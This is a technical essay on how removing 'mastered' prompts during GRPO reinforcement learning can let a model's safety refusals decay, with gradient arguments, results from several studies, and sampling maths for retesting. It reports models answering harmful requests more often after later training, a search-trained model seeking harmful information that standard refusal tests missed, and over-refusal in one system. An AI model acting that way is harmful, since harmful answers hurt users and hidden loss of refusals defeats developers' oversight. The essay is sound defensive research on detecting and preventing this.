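Let p be the trained model's probability of refusing, v its log-odds of refusing, and v₀ the reference model's log-odds. If a refusal earns 1 and an answer earns 0, the gradient of the average reward with respect to v is p(1 − p). The gradient of the KL penalty is β|v − v₀| times as large, where β is the penalty's weight. Suppose the reference model refuses 99% of the time and the trained model has fallen to 95%. The KL gradient is then about 7% as large as the reward gradient with the weight of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, and less than 0.2% as large with the weight of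 0.001 from *DeepSeek-R1*. Losing the corrective reward therefore matters much more than losing the KL penalty.

Both gradients also contain the factor p(1 − p), so they shrink toward zero as p approaches 0. Once the model almost always answers a harmful request, the KL penalty does little to restore the refusal. In Che and colleagues' experiment, both gradients were practically zero after the collapse. A penalty can slow the early stages of forgetting, but a developer can't rely on it to reverse a complete loss of refusals.

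DAPO, the ReMind experiments, and the safety training in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) all omit the KL penalty, so filtering has none to remove.

Beacon adds its extra penalty to harmless prompts, whereas Liao and colleagues add a KL penalty only to mastered ones. Their penalty compares the model before and after each update and applies only when the change exceeds a set margin. This limits sudden changes, but many smaller changes could still add up to a large one. In the ReMind comparison, their method reached 61.30%, about one point above GRPO and nearly three below ReMind. Reviewing mastered problems thus helped more than limiting how fast the model's responses to them could change.

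### Evidence from refusals

No study isolates the filter's effect on refusals. The closest evidence comes from models that learned to refuse and were then trained on data without safety prompts. A filter produces similar conditions once a model reliably refuses every harmful prompt in its training set.

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a Mistral model and a Qwen model on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They then trained the models further on general instructions, mathematics or helpfulness. Safety declined in all three cases. The decline was greater when the later training changed the model's output probabilities more, and smaller for larger models.

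The helpfulness training is the most relevant because it also used GRPO. The models learned to write longer and more helpful responses to 15,000 ordinary prompts. Their answers to harmful requests also became more detailed, and safety fell in every model tested.

Sabbaghi and colleagues propose changing the original safety training so that refusals last longer. Their method, FRPO, replaces the average reward with

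−λ log E[exp(−r / λ)]

where r is the reward and E is the average over responses. This gives low-scoring responses more weight. With λ = 0.2, a response that scores 0.2 lower than another counts about 2.7 times as much. Models trained with FRPO lost less safety than those trained with GRPO, and the Mistral model learned mathematics equally well afterwards. But FRPO doesn't solve the problem of uniform groups, because responses with equal rewards also get equal weights.

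They also tried replay, which mixes old training data into new training. They took 5% of the safety prompts, had the trained model write new responses, and added the prompts and responses to the mathematics data. FRPO with replay preserved more safety than GRPO with replay. Like the review of old problems in the ReMind experiments, this suggests that a small amount of old material can help a model retain what it has learned.

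*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* provides evidence against widespread forgetting. The share of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points across models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, but rose by 24.8 points in models trained on worked solutions with supervised fine-tuning.

That average includes base models, which had few refusals to lose. Three of the models were instruction-tuned from the start and already refused many harmful requests. On the largest test set (1,000 requests), all three gave more harmful responses after reinforcement learning.

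| Model and later training | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |

The change for code is too small to mean much, but the increase for the 32-billion-parameter model is well beyond sampling error. That model's average over all five test sets rose only from 9.5% to 10.2%, because its results on the smaller sets mostly stayed the same or improved. Reinforcement learning on other tasks may therefore weaken refusals of some kinds of request while leaving average safety almost unchanged.

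The wording of refusals may also affect how well a model retains them during further training. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared fixed refusals, such as a standard apology, with responses that explained why the particular request was harmful. They trained models on one kind or the other, then trained them further on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows the share of harmful responses before and after that second stage.

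| Model | Fixed refusals | Explained refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% → 75% | 29% → 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% → 87% | 11% → 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42% → 80% | 35% → 61% |

Models trained on explained refusals ended up safer in every case, but only Llama clearly lost less safety in the second stage, and Qwen lost slightly more. Zhang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and a method based on pairwise preferences, so the results may not carry over to GRPO. If they do, a pass-or-fail reward would be a poor guide to which prompts are safe to remove, since a stock apology and a specific explanation both score 1. A developer could more often retest the prompts that the model answers with stock refusals.

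A standard refusal test may miss some lost refusals. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained models to answer factual questions by using a search engine. Afterwards, the models' refusal scores on ordinary harmful requests were within one percentage point of the original scores, but under some conditions the models were much more likely to search for harmful information. Developers who train a model to use tools therefore need to test its tool calls as well as its written answers.

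### Detecting a fall in refusals

Retesting can reveal a modest loss with little sampling. Suppose a model used to refuse 50 mastered prompts every time and now refuses each of them 95% of the time. The chance that eight rollouts on one prompt include an unsafe response is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

The test should therefore flag about 50 × 0.34 ≈ 17 prompts. It requires 400 responses, about a tenth of the number generated in a training step with 512 prompts and eight rollouts each.

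The developer also needs to know how many prompts the test would flag if nothing had changed. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals at random, the test would flag about four prompts even if the model still refused every time. If the refusal rate fell to 95%, it would flag about 19. With an alarm set at ten prompts, false alarms and missed losses would each occur less than 1% of the time. A fall to 99% would be much harder to detect, because it would add only about as many flags as the judge's errors.

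The loss may also be concentrated in a few prompts. If the model still refuses 95% of harmful prompts every time but always answers the other 5%, a random sample of 50 prompts has an 8% chance of missing all the ones it now answers. Sampling one response to each of 400 prompts would almost certainly detect this loss, and would detect a drop to a 95% refusal rate on every prompt equally well. Testing many prompts once is therefore better for checking whether refusals have weakened overall, while several rollouts per prompt are more useful for finding which prompts need more training.

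### Safeguards during training

A developer can combine four measures:

- **Log results before filtering.** Record the pass rate of every sampled group and count all-pass, mixed and all-fail groups separately for harmful and borderline prompts.
- **Keep a fixed test set.** Include harmful and borderline prompts that never appear in training, and use the same judge and temperature each time.
- **Retest mastered prompts.** Sample new responses to prompts that the filter has removed, whether from a solved pool or a queue like ReMind's.
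- **Return prompts that have slipped.** Train on the mixed group from the retest immediately, then keep the prompt in training until it has passed several reviews.

Retests identify training prompts that can restore lost refusals. Training on those prompts can restore the refusals for them while the model still refuses similar requests less reliably than before. The fixed test set would show this remaining weakness because its prompts stay out of training.

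Mastered prompts need retesting whether they are harmful or borderline. If a developer returns only the harmful ones to training, the model is pushed to refuse more without also being pushed to answer borderline questions. This imbalance may have contributed to the over-refusal in CHASE. Someone should also read some of the flagged responses before training on them, in case the judge was wrong.

### Is periodic evaluation enough?

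A simpler policy is to filter freely, test the model at regular intervals and return to an earlier checkpoint if safety falls. The tests would require little extra sampling. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* sampled eight responses to each of 64 prompts per training step and evaluated its model every 40 steps. A test with 400 responses at that interval would add about 2% to the sampling. The small average changes in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* suggest that many runs would never need further action.

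But the average in that study hid a clear rise for one model on one test set, and Yang and colleagues' search experiment shows that a standard test can miss a change entirely. Developers who rely on evaluation therefore need separate results for each type of request and tests that match how people will use the model. Returning to an earlier checkpoint also discards what the model has since learned about other tasks, and the loss may recur if the training data stays the same.

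Periodic evaluation is probably enough for a run that uses dynamic sampling over several epochs, because GRPO can correct a weakened refusal when the prompt comes up again. If the prompts are permanently removed, or the run has only one epoch, evaluation can detect the loss, but the developer has to put harmful prompts back into training to repair it.
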